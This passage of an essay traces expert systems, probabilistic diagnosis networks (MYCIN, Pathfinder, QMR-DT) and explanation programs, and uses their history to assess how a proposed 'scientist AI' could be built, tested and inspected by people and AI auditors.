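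Lenat's reply is much weaker when engineers combine knowledge bases. The two versions of the demolished table contradict each other about whether the object still exists, and adding more facts to either one won't reconcile them. Engineers need a translation, such as "whenever DOLCE has wood constituting a table, BFO has wood with a table function". This translation fails when the leg is replaced, because DOLCE then has a second quantity of wood while BFO still has the first portion.

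In 2014 Zubeida Khan and Keet measured how often such translations succeed. Their program moved ontologies of particular subjects between DOLCE, BFO and a third upper ontology, GFO. On average, 36% of the links to the old upper ontology had an exact equivalent in the new one, with a range of 2% to 82%. In *Ontology pattern substitution* (2024), Dawson and Keet translated whole patterns of statements instead of single categories. Their program encoded the patterns correctly, but the number of substitutions it could make was limited because the ontologies it worked on were only partly aligned with the upper ones.

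Cyc's builders could avoid choosing between rival classifications by putting them in separate microtheories. Forbus gives the example of a robot that counts as a person in one context but not in another. But answering a question that draws on both contexts still requires a lifting rule.

### Do sentences avoid the problem?

Both teams started from the same English description of the table and accepted every sentence in it. They disagreed only when they translated it into logic. This is encouraging for a scientist AI because its variables are sentences. The Predictor could give a high probability to "the wood is still there after the demolition" without settling whether the table and the wood were the same thing.

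The dispute returns if a user asks how many objects were in the room, or whether the thing that used to be the table still exists. Further measurement wouldn't help, because the answer depends on a convention about words. If the Predictor returned 0.5, the user might think the number reflected uncertainty about what happened to the table. Until the user states the convention, a sentence answering the question may be neither true nor false, in which case it can't name a statement-variable.

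The Predictor also has to learn when differently worded statements mean the same thing. Bengio and colleagues want the whole pattern of evidence, not just the wording, to anchor the meaning of a hypothesis. One test they propose is to compare the probabilities the Predictor gives to paraphrases. If it gives 0.9 to "the table is made of oak" and 0.7 to "oak is the material of the table", at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more, because both statements have the same correct probability. The test can detect this error even when nobody knows what the table is made of.

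Language models have often failed tests of this kind. In 2025 Riccardo Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions in six common benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly. A Predictor would be trained differently, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that a model can answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is reworded.

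The opposite error, where a system treats different things as the same, is harder to find by paraphrasing. The language models that merged duplicate classes for GPTKB 2.0 sometimes made this error, and in a medical ontology a wrong merge could apply one disease's treatment to another. A Predictor doesn't merge classes explicitly, but it could make the same mistake by giving two diseases the same probabilities. To catch this, testers need pairs of sentences that look alike but should get different answers.

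Choosing the test sentences still requires some decisions about categories. In the BFO version of the case, "the object in the dining room ceased to exist" is false and "the object in the dining room ceased to be a table" is true. Under DOLCE's account of the table as an artifact, the table can't stop being a table without ceasing to exist. A tester who demanded equal probabilities for the two sentences would penalise a Predictor for using BFO's categories. Sentences on which both accounts agree, such as "nobody can eat at the table any more", would be safer tests.

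## Did attaching probabilities solve the problem?

A knowledge base with clear categories and sensible rules may still need a way to represent uncertainty. A swollen lymph node can indicate cancer or a passing infection, and a doctor may have to act before knowing which. From the 1970s on, some builders handled this by attaching numbers to their hand-written statements. By 1991, a group at Stanford had turned a knowledge base covering most of internal medicine into a single probability model. These medical programs are the scientist AI's closest predecessors because they also assigned probabilities to readable statements.

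### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. A positive factor raised belief in the rule's conclusion and a negative one lowered it, with 1 meaning proof and −1 meaning disproof. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.5 made 0.9. If one rule supported the conclusion and the other opposed it, MYCIN added the factors and divided the sum by one minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.7 and −0.5 made 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

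MYCIN's designers defined these factors in terms of probability, so that a factor of 0.7 removes 70% of the remaining doubt about a conclusion and a factor of −0.5 removes half the belief in it. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that under this definition the result depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose a conclusion starts with a probability of 0.4. Applying the factor of 0.7 first raises the probability to 0.82, and the factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

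Heckerman repaired MYCIN's factors by reinterpreting each one as a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. One version of his translation turns 0.7 into a ratio of 3.33 and −0.5 into a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying them gives 1.67, which translates back into the 0.4 that MYCIN's formula produced. The conclusion's probability then goes from 0.4 to 0.53, whichever piece of evidence comes first. MYCIN's way of combining rules was therefore equivalent to Bayes' rule with an unstated assumption that, once we know whether the conclusion is true or false, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of another.

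That assumption usually fails when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three infections, A, B or C, and a positive test has a fixed certainty factor for C. "Not C" means B if earlier evidence has ruled out A, and it means A if earlier evidence has ruled out B. The factor can be right in both cases only if A and B produce positive tests equally often, which would mean the test can't tell A from B.

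MYCIN's formula for chains of rules had a different fault. Evidence against an intermediate conclusion had no effect on the conclusions that followed from it. In Heckerman's example, liking solo backpacking suggests that someone isn't an extrovert, and extroverts are more likely to do social work. Knowing that someone likes solo backpacking should therefore make it a little less likely that they do social work, but MYCIN's formula leaves the likelihood unchanged.

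The deeper problem is that uncertain rules don't work in isolation. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, whatever else is true of them. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) contrasts this with a rule that peritonitis (inflammation of the lining of the abdomen) suggests appendicitis with a certainty factor of 0.7. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, that points to a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which would explain the peritonitis and make appendicitis less likely. The rule still raises the probability of appendicitis by the same amount, because a certainty factor can't depend on what else might have caused the peritonitis.

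MYCIN nevertheless matched the specialists in its blinded trial, so faulty arithmetic doesn't always lead to bad advice. A treatment that covers the likely causes can be right even if the probabilities behind it are somewhat wrong.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and their direct dependencies that encodes a joint probability distribution. An arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly, often from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. *A Treatment Decision Model for Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026), a recent medical example, uses the standard formula:

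P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the patient with abdominal pain, a small network could have arrows from appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy to peritonitis, and from ectopic pregnancy to bleeding. A complete joint distribution over these four true-or-false variables has 15 independent numbers. The network needs only eight: one for each of the two causes, four for peritonitis and two for bleeding. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. A network of thirty such variables, none with more than two parents, needs at most 120 numbers instead of more than a billion.

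This example uses invented figures to show how the network handles the bleeding. Suppose 10% of these patients have appendicitis and, independently, 5% have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Either condition alone leads to peritonitis half the time, both together 75% of the time, and neither 1% of the time. Bleeding occurs in 70% of patients with the ectopic pregnancy and 5% of those without it. Finding peritonitis then raises the probability of appendicitis from 0.10 to 0.62. Finding bleeding as well lowers it to 0.24, without anyone having to write a rule connecting bleeding with appendicitis.

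The network also lets experts give the numbers they know best. Physicians find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. The second number also varies between hospitals, because it depends on how common each disease is there. A Bayesian network can store the first number and use Bayes' rule to calculate the second.

### Thousands of numbers from one pathologist

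Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, helped pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node samples. It covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. Pathologists needed the help. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, specialists changed as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

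The team came to probability only after trying other methods. The first version of its system used logical rules and annoyed the team's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, by asking questions that were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team also considered fuzzy logic, which assigns degrees to vague terms such as "rare", but found that specialists didn't agree on what those terms meant. One specialist called a type of cell rare if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, while another called it rare if there were one to ten. The team got the experts to agree on definitions instead.

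The next version used Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability in which evidence supports sets of hypotheses. Nathwani was satisfied with it. Without telling him, his colleagues replaced it with Bayes' rule and the simplifying assumption that, given the disease, all features are independent. After a few cases, he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate. Heckerman's later formal study, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), confirmed the improvement and found that Bayes' rule also did better than certainty factors.

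The independence assumption was still false. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the spaces between them have collapsed. The team therefore built a fuller version with arrows between features. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani:

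| | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the system | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours of construction | 48 | 82 |
| Expert's average rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases where the best diagnosis matched the expert's | 47 | 50 |

The fuller version needed more probabilities but fewer judgements, because Nathwani could give one set of figures for a whole group of diseases that a feature didn't distinguish. He spent 39 hours on 13,736 numbers, or about ten seconds each, while the early Cyc team took 80 minutes to write a rule. The comparison is a little unfair because the network's structure took another 35 hours, but attaching numbers was plainly not what made the work slow.

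Modelling the dependencies between features helped partly in a way the team hadn't expected. The fuller version was clearly better in 12 cases, but the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other in only three of them. In five others, modelling the dependencies had helped Nathwani give better probabilities. For example, he could now give separate probabilities for the colour of the material inside each type of large cell, instead of averaging over the types in his head.

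To judge whether this was worth the effort, the team asked Nathwani what risk of immediate death he would accept to avoid the consequences of each wrong diagnosis. By this measure, the simpler version's errors were as bad for a patient, on average, as a 340-in-a-million chance of death, and the fuller version's were as bad as a 16-in-a-million chance. Nathwani valued a one-in-a-million chance at $20, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 a patient. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the few cases where a version disagreed with him, and the team estimated an 8% probability that so large a difference would arise by chance.

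The evaluation also used an unusual standard of correctness. The right answer for each case was the judgement of Nathwani, who had supplied the program's probabilities, based on the features that another pathologist had entered. The results are good evidence that a network can reproduce an expert's reasoning, but weaker evidence that it finds the right disease. Heckerman and Nathwani report that when they used the true disease as the standard, the second pathologist's mistakes in recognising features completely hid the difference between the two versions.

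### 534 diseases and 4,040 findings

Lymph-node diseases rarely occur together in one piece of tissue, so Pathfinder's builders could assume that each sample had exactly one. In general medicine, patients often have several diseases at once. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, could handle such patients, but it ranked diseases with an improvised scoring scheme. Its builders rated each link between a disease and a finding in two ways. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding, and the evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggests the disease. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* puts the work on INTERNIST-1 and its successor, QMR, at about 25 person-years.

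Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, turned this store into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. It has a layer of 534 diseases, a layer of 4,040 findings, and 40,740 arrows from diseases to the findings they can cause. The prior probabilities came from records of about 192,000 hospital patients discharged in 1984 and ranged from 0.02 for common conditions such as asthma to 0.00002 for a rare hormonal syndrome.

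An average finding in this network has ten possible causes, and a full table for ten causes has 1,024 rows. The team avoided such tables with a formula called the noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease produces the finding, or fails to, independently of the others:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here q₁ is the probability that the first disease would produce the finding by itself, and the product covers only the diseases the patient has. The leak is the probability that the finding appears for some other reason, such as a laboratory error or a disease missing from the network. The finding is absent only if all these causes fail to produce it.

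One of INTERNIST-1's main developers translated the five frequencies into probabilities of 2.5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 98.5%. Take a finding with a leak of 1% and two possible causes, disease A with frequency 3 and disease B with frequency 2:

| Diseases present | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| A only | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 |
| B only | 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.208 |
| Both | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.604 |

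With ten possible diseases, the formula needs only ten values of q and a leak.

Shwe and colleagues acknowledged where their assumptions fail. The network treats diseases as independent before any findings are known, but a narrowed aortic valve greatly raises the risk of heart failure. It treats muscle weakness and constipation as unrelated once the disease is known, although in one disease both result from high calcium in the blood. It also treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack, because every arrow has to run from a disease to a finding. They planned to test the simple network first and then relax the assumptions that hurt its performance most.

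### Why one diagnosis took 94 minutes

QMR-DT has to calculate the probability of each disease given everything the doctor found. In principle, it must consider all 2⁵³⁴ combinations of 534 diseases. The noisy-OR simplifies this for absent findings. If a finding is absent, every disease the patient has must have failed to produce it. The probability of its absence is therefore a product with one factor per disease, so the program can handle each disease separately.

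A finding that is present has a probability of one minus such a product. With two present findings, the program has to multiply two of these expressions:

(1 − a) × (1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

Here, a and b are the probabilities that the first and second findings would be absent. Each of the four terms on the right is again a plain product that the program can sum disease by disease. Each additional present finding doubles the number of terms. Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm, from *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, works this way. It is fast when ten findings are present, which gives 1,024 terms, but forty would give about 1.1 trillion.

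In 1990 Gregory Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT group, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. In the second part of the QMR-DT study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) note that this also applies to two-layer networks like theirs, so they estimated the disease probabilities by sampling. Their program generated 40,000 imaginary patients with various combinations of diseases and weighted each by how well the diseases explained the real patient's findings.

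Most imaginary patients drawn at random would be wasted. If two independent diseases each affect one person in a thousand, both occur together in one person in a million, and 40,000 random patients would probably include nobody with both. The program started with diseases that a quick calculation had suggested, shifted its sampling towards those that looked more likely as it ran, and adjusted the weights to compensate.

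The team tested the sampler on 23 teaching cases. It took 94 minutes a case on average, while QMR's old scoring scheme took 5 to 20 seconds, although they ran on different computers. The two didn't differ significantly in how high they ranked the right disease. A simple version of Bayes' rule that assumed only one disease took three seconds and did slightly better than the sampler, though again not significantly. It had an unfair advantage because every test patient had only one disease.

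Replacing scores with probabilities therefore did not make the diagnoses measurably better, though twenty-three easy cases were too few to reveal a modest improvement. Probabilities did make the output more meaningful, because a doctor can weigh a 0.3 probability of cancer against the risks of a biopsy but can't do this with a score.

One test case, a man with a hormonal disease called primary aldosteronism, exposed an error that could not have occurred under the scoring scheme. The hospital statistics gave 3,000 as both the total number of patients with the disease and the number of women with it. The program inferred that no men had it and set men's prior probability of the disease to zero, so no finding could raise the probability for this patient. The figures had been rounded or had left out small groups. The team replaced the zero with an estimate of 1,000 men and ran the case again.

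Two runs of the sampler gave similar probabilities on the simple cases, with a correlation of 0.93 for the leading diseases. They disagreed on many harder cases, which had more findings and several diseases. With a later refinement of the sampling method, the runs also agreed on complicated cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* studied this family of methods on the same network.

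Other researchers looked for alternatives to sampling. The search-based method concentrates on the combinations of diseases that carry most of the probability and calculates upper and lower limits for the rest. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999) replaces the troublesome formula for some positive findings with a simpler one that treats each disease separately, and keeps the exact formula for the others. All these methods give up some accuracy or certainty for speed, and none can be both fast and accurate on every network. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probabilities to within a fixed error is NP-hard.

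### From the laboratory to the clinic

The commercial version of Pathfinder had about 200 users in 1992, and its makers considered it a success. But large diagnostic networks never became routine in medicine. Slow inference can't be the main reason, because computers soon became thousands of times faster. The projects' own reports suggest several other reasons.

Somebody had to translate each patient's findings into the program's vocabulary. To record in INTERNIST-1's terms that a patient had no heart murmur, a user would have had to mark more than 40 types of murmur as absent. Middleton and colleagues marked one common type and hoped that would be enough. They couldn't enter a summary such as "otherwise normal". A busy doctor would have had to do this for every patient, and it would have helped least in the ordinary cases that fill most of the day.

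Networks also need upkeep. Pathfinder's fuller version did worse than the simpler one in one of the 53 cases because of a maintenance error. Nathwani could skip any probability that depended on a combination of features he considered impossible, but if he later decided the combination was possible, he had to remember to go back and add the probability. The team made several such mistakes despite checking for them. XCON's engineers faced the same trouble when a change to one rule had effects elsewhere.

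A network can also fall behind as medicine changes. *Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect* (2022) describes a network for a form of leukaemia. The network left out two important new groups of drugs, although the latest guidelines already recommended them as first treatments. Its builders say this was because collecting the knowledge had taken too long. An expert also had to "guesstimate" some probabilities because nobody had published the clinical data.

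Networks for a single decision avoid some of these difficulties. *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model* (2020) estimates whether a cancer of the womb has spread to the lymph nodes. In one example, entering four test results raises the probability from 8.6% to 77.7%. Surgeons already have such results, and the estimate is directly relevant to the operation. However, somebody must build and maintain a separate network for each decision.

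A language model could now draft QMR-DT's 40,740 links for about $7 at GPTKB 2.0's price per triple. Paying a person to check each link for one minute would cost about $34,000. In that minute, the person could often confirm that a disease can cause a finding, but not that it does so in 20% of patients. That figure has to come from counting patients. Where nobody has counted them, as with parts of the leukaemia network, there is no published figure for a language model to reproduce, so its estimate would be a guess, as the expert's was.

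### Learning the probabilities

A scientist AI's Predictor would avoid much of this work. It would accept "the patient has no heart murmur" as an ordinary sentence and learn its probabilities from data. Nobody would have to declare that diseases are independent or that smoking follows from heart attacks. If the data show that a narrowed valve leads to heart failure, the Predictor can learn this without an engineer adding an arrow.

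QMR-DT also repeated its 94 minutes of sampling for every patient, whereas the Predictor would do most of its computing once, in training. This saves computing if people ask many questions, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Cooper, Dagum and Luby identified. A network of practical size will probably give very inaccurate answers to some questions, and its designers have to hope that nobody needs those questions answered.

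When a single pass isn't good enough, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to average over statements that the Explainer samples. This method resembles QMR-DT's imaginary patients and can fail in the same way. Suppose a drug harms 1% of patients with healthy kidneys and 90% of patients with kidney failure, and this patient has a 10% chance of kidney failure. The patient's risk of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.10. If the Explainer samples five explanations at the correct rates, there is a 59% chance that none of them includes kidney failure, and the system's estimate is then 0.01. Fifty samples reduce that chance to about 0.5%.

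If the Explainer proposes kidney failure once in a hundred times when it should do so once in ten, a plain average settles at about 0.02 however many samples the system draws. QMR-DT's sampler corrected for this kind of imbalance by adjusting the weights, and a scientist AI could do the same by counting each mention of kidney failure ten times. But it would have to get the 10% figure from the Predictor. If the Predictor wrongly put kidney failure at 1%, the correction would leave the answer at 0.02.

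QMR-DT's builders could look for sampling errors by running the program twice, but asking the same Predictor twice for a single-pass answer doesn't help, because the network will return the same number. Comparing two Predictors from separate training runs would be a better check, but training the second would be expensive, and both might make the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues propose training the system to estimate how far to trust its own answers. This could be useful, but the estimate would also come from a trained network and need testing like any other answer.

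In the same 2025 paper they argue that more computing power makes the system more accurate by bringing the network closer to the training objective's single best solution. QMR-DT's sampler had a similar property, with a firmer guarantee. For any patient, enough samples would give the probabilities that the model implied, even where the model's assumptions were false. A neural network can reach its best solution only if it is also large enough to represent that solution and training finds it. The history of these systems offers no evidence on either condition, because their builders never trained a network to replace the calculation.

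Researchers could measure this error on models whose exact answers they can calculate. For example, Quickscore computes QMR-DT's exact probabilities for any patient with few positive findings. They could train a small Predictor on simulated patients from QMR-DT, compare its answers with the exact ones, and see how quickly the errors grow for rare diseases and unusual combinations. Poor results would be a clear warning, since QMR-DT has only two layers and its builders wrote down every assumption in it. But even if the Predictor did well, that wouldn't show it could learn medicine from journals and hospital records, where nobody has the exact answers.

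## Can people inspect a model made of millions of statements?

Writing a model in readable statements should let people find its mistakes before anyone relies on them. The builders of expert systems also hoped that readable reasoning would persuade users to accept their programs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both specialists and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. MYCIN therefore let doctors type WHY whenever it asked them a question.

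In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed the rule that used the answer, a rule about whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY twice more, and the program printed a rule about steroids and then one about which bacteria were causing the meningitis. These replies described the program's reasoning accurately, but they were much less useful for teaching than MYCIN's builders had expected.

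### What the tetracycline rule left out

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The reasoning behind it goes like this:

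1. Tetracycline builds up in a child's growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
3. People don't want discoloured teeth, so doctors avoid giving the drug to children.

A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth can tell when to break the rule against giving it to them. If the infection might kill the child, saving the child matters more than the colour of the teeth. MYCIN's rule didn't include the reason, so it would have looked the same if tetracycline had been fatal to children.

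The specialists hadn't deliberately held anything back. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reports that physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. MYCIN could also work without them, and its knowledge base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

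The order of the conditions also hid information. One rule links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, but first checks that the patient is over 17. The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. A student could easily misread it as a medical finding that alcohol raises the risk only in adults.

In other places the order was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given conclusion in the order people had entered them, which partly determined the order of its questions. GUIDON could not tell students which parts of the order to imitate.

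Clancey wrote another program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. It justified the alcoholism rule with the facts that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences. He and his colleagues also reorganised MYCIN into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy for diagnosis separate from the medical facts. To do this, they spent many hours with the people who had written the original rules, working out what the rules were for.

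### A program that kept its reasons

Swartout's *XPLAIN* paper (1983) describes a similar problem with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, the program's explanation was that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but gave no medical reason. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

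His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program from two stores of knowledge. The first contained medical facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis can both contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm. The second contained general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN combined them into an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis when potassium is low, and kept a record of how it did so. The new program could use this record to explain that it needed the potassium level because of the risk to the heart.

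Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. But myxedema didn't meet the new method's requirement that the condition's effects add to the drug's. Swartout searched the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug accumulates. The old program could already print every step of its thyroid adjustment, but those steps didn't show the error. This is only one case, but it is good evidence that having to state reasons can reveal mistakes that a trace of the program's steps would not.

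XPLAIN's explanations also had to stop somewhere. People still had to write the facts and general methods, and the developer had to supply numerical weights when a calculation needed them. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program but not all of it. Clancey points out that explanations have no natural end, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. By 1993 he thought a system's transparency depended partly on its users and how they worked.

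### Did explanations help people catch mistakes?

MYCIN's blinded trial compared prescriptions, so it couldn't show whether the explanations helped anyone. Swartout expected a good explanation to reveal when a program was being pushed beyond its expertise, but users would notice this only if they read the explanation critically. Dijkstra's *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999) applied a psychological theory of persuasion to people who accept an expert system's wrong advice. In this theory, people sometimes weigh a message's arguments and sometimes rely on cues such as how expert the source seems.

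In later experiments with other kinds of decision aid, explanations sometimes helped people detect wrong outputs and sometimes made them rely on the system too much. When a system for managing diabetes explained its advice with rules, users understood the system slightly better, but their decisions didn't improve. The explanations also seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right, because people may learn the faulty reasoning and use it later. Explanations are therefore probably most useful to people who already know enough about the subject to notice mistakes in them.

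### Reading 30 million assertions

A single reader who spent ten seconds on each of Cyc's 30 million assertions would need about 42 working years. At $50 an hour this would cost $4.2 million, or about 2% of what Cyc cost to build, so reading everything once is affordable. Checking how the assertions work together is not. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named microtheories at about 10,000. If each contained 3,000 assertions, the work would be as follows:

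| What to check | Number of checks | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Each assertion | 30 million | 42 person-years |
| Each pair within a microtheory | 45 billion | 62,000 person-years |
| Each pair in the whole knowledge base | 450 trillion | 625 million person-years |

Even the labour estimate in the middle row is about 30 times what went into building Cyc, and it leaves out pairs that interact across microtheories. XCON had only a few thousand rules, yet its engineers found that a correct new rule could spoil the effect of an old one.

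Pairs are not enough either, because some mistakes need more than two assertions. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc can work out that someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The argument uses these assertions, among others:

- People love their children.
- When someone you love achieves something significant, it makes you happy.
- Taking a first step is a significant achievement.
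- People smile when something makes them happy.

A reviewer would reasonably approve all four assertions. But if the girl takes her first step towards a busy road, they still imply that her parent is smiling, unless somebody has entered an exception for danger. Each assertion looks right on its own, so a reviewer would have to think of a case like this to notice that the exception was missing.

Long arguments are also hard to judge by checking each step, because the small risks of error in default assertions add up. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. For a 95% chance that a hundred independent steps are all correct, each step must be correct about 99.95% of the time, and nobody can tell in ten seconds whether "people love their children" is that reliable.

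Reading only the argument for one answer is much more practical. At a minute a step, a hundred steps take less than two hours. Cyc also collects arguments against an answer, but it can't show an objection that nobody entered or that it failed to find in another microtheory. In the road example, the trace would contain four reasonable assertions and no mention of traffic.

People can sometimes test an argument without reading the rest of the knowledge base. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might connect a patient's mutation with a disease. One chain, ending in early osteoporosis, also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. Such checks are useful because a large enough knowledge base may also contain a plausible chain between a mutation and a disease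 that occur together only by chance.

All these estimates are for readers who know CycL and the conventions of each microtheory. Academics outside Cycorp found the system difficult to use. Most people would need far more than ten seconds per assertion.

### Questioning a scientist AI

Under the scientist AI plan, users would see a short trace of the Explainer's statements, which is closer to reading one argument than reading a whole knowledge base. Bengio and colleagues (2025) want users to be able to question any part of an explanation and get more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

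Users would have to choose their questions carefully. If every statement rests on five others, tracing one statement's support three levels down means reading 155 statements, which takes about two and a half hours at a minute each. Tracing it five levels down means reading 3,905 statements, which takes about 65 hours.

The trace is most informative when its statements help produce the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that training would then penalise a plausible rationale that didn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent. This is an advantage over what Swartout calls canned text, explanations that programmers write in advance for parts of a program and can forget to update when they change the code. But if the Predictor answers in a single pass and the Explainer supplies reasons only afterwards, those reasons may have played no part in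 the answer, so they could misdescribe how it was produced, as outdated canned text does.

Even a trace that did produce the answer can leave out the most important fact. In the earlier example of the drug and kidney failure, a reader would often see a reassuring number and five sensible statements, none of them about the kidneys.

In 2025 the designers wrote that the system's quick answers, which are often more precise, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but also predicts its movement by an intuition they can't put into words. The 2026 paper adds that the network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses. This seriously limits inspection, because users can question only what the system can put into words.

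### Having other AI systems check the rest

People could still read the training records, but one person reading a billion of them at ten seconds each would need almost 1,400 working years. A person could instead check 30,000 random records, at a minute each, in a quarter of a working year. If they found no claim misfiled as a fact, the rate of such errors would probably be below one in 10,000. As with GPTKB's triples, though, sampling doesn't locate the errors that remain.

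Bengio and colleagues suggest that another AI could question the system in place of a person. If each comparison cost what it cost to produce a triple for GPTKB 2.0, a model could make all 45 billion comparisons within Cyc's microtheories for about $8 million. Comparing two assertions would probably cost more, so this is a low estimate. But if the model raised a false alarm on one pair in a thousand, people would have 45 million alarms to check, which is more than the 30 million assertions themselves. At a minute each, checking them would take 375 person-years.

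An AI judge could also miss real errors. In the tests of GPTKB 2.0, the AI judge rated 0.5% of its sample false, while human checkers rated 2% of theirs false. If this difference is real, the judge missed most of the false triples, but the human sample was too small to be sure. The tests also covered only single facts. Checking a long argument or noticing a missing consideration is harder. No trusted program can check claims about medicine the way one can check a 17-million-line proof.

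Adding more AI auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If one auditor misses 10% of errors and a second independently misses 10%, together they miss 1%. If both learned from the same faulty textbook, they may miss the same 10%. Testers could estimate what share of errors an auditor misses by planting known errors in the records, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

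Clancey wrote in 1993 that, if he could start again, he would give medical students MYCIN itself and challenge them to defeat it. They would look in the clinic for new cases where it failed, then explain why. People and AI systems could do the same with a Predictor, in medicine or any other field where somebody can find out the right answer. They wouldn't need to read the model, and a persuasive explanation wouldn't hide a wrong answer once the outcome was known.
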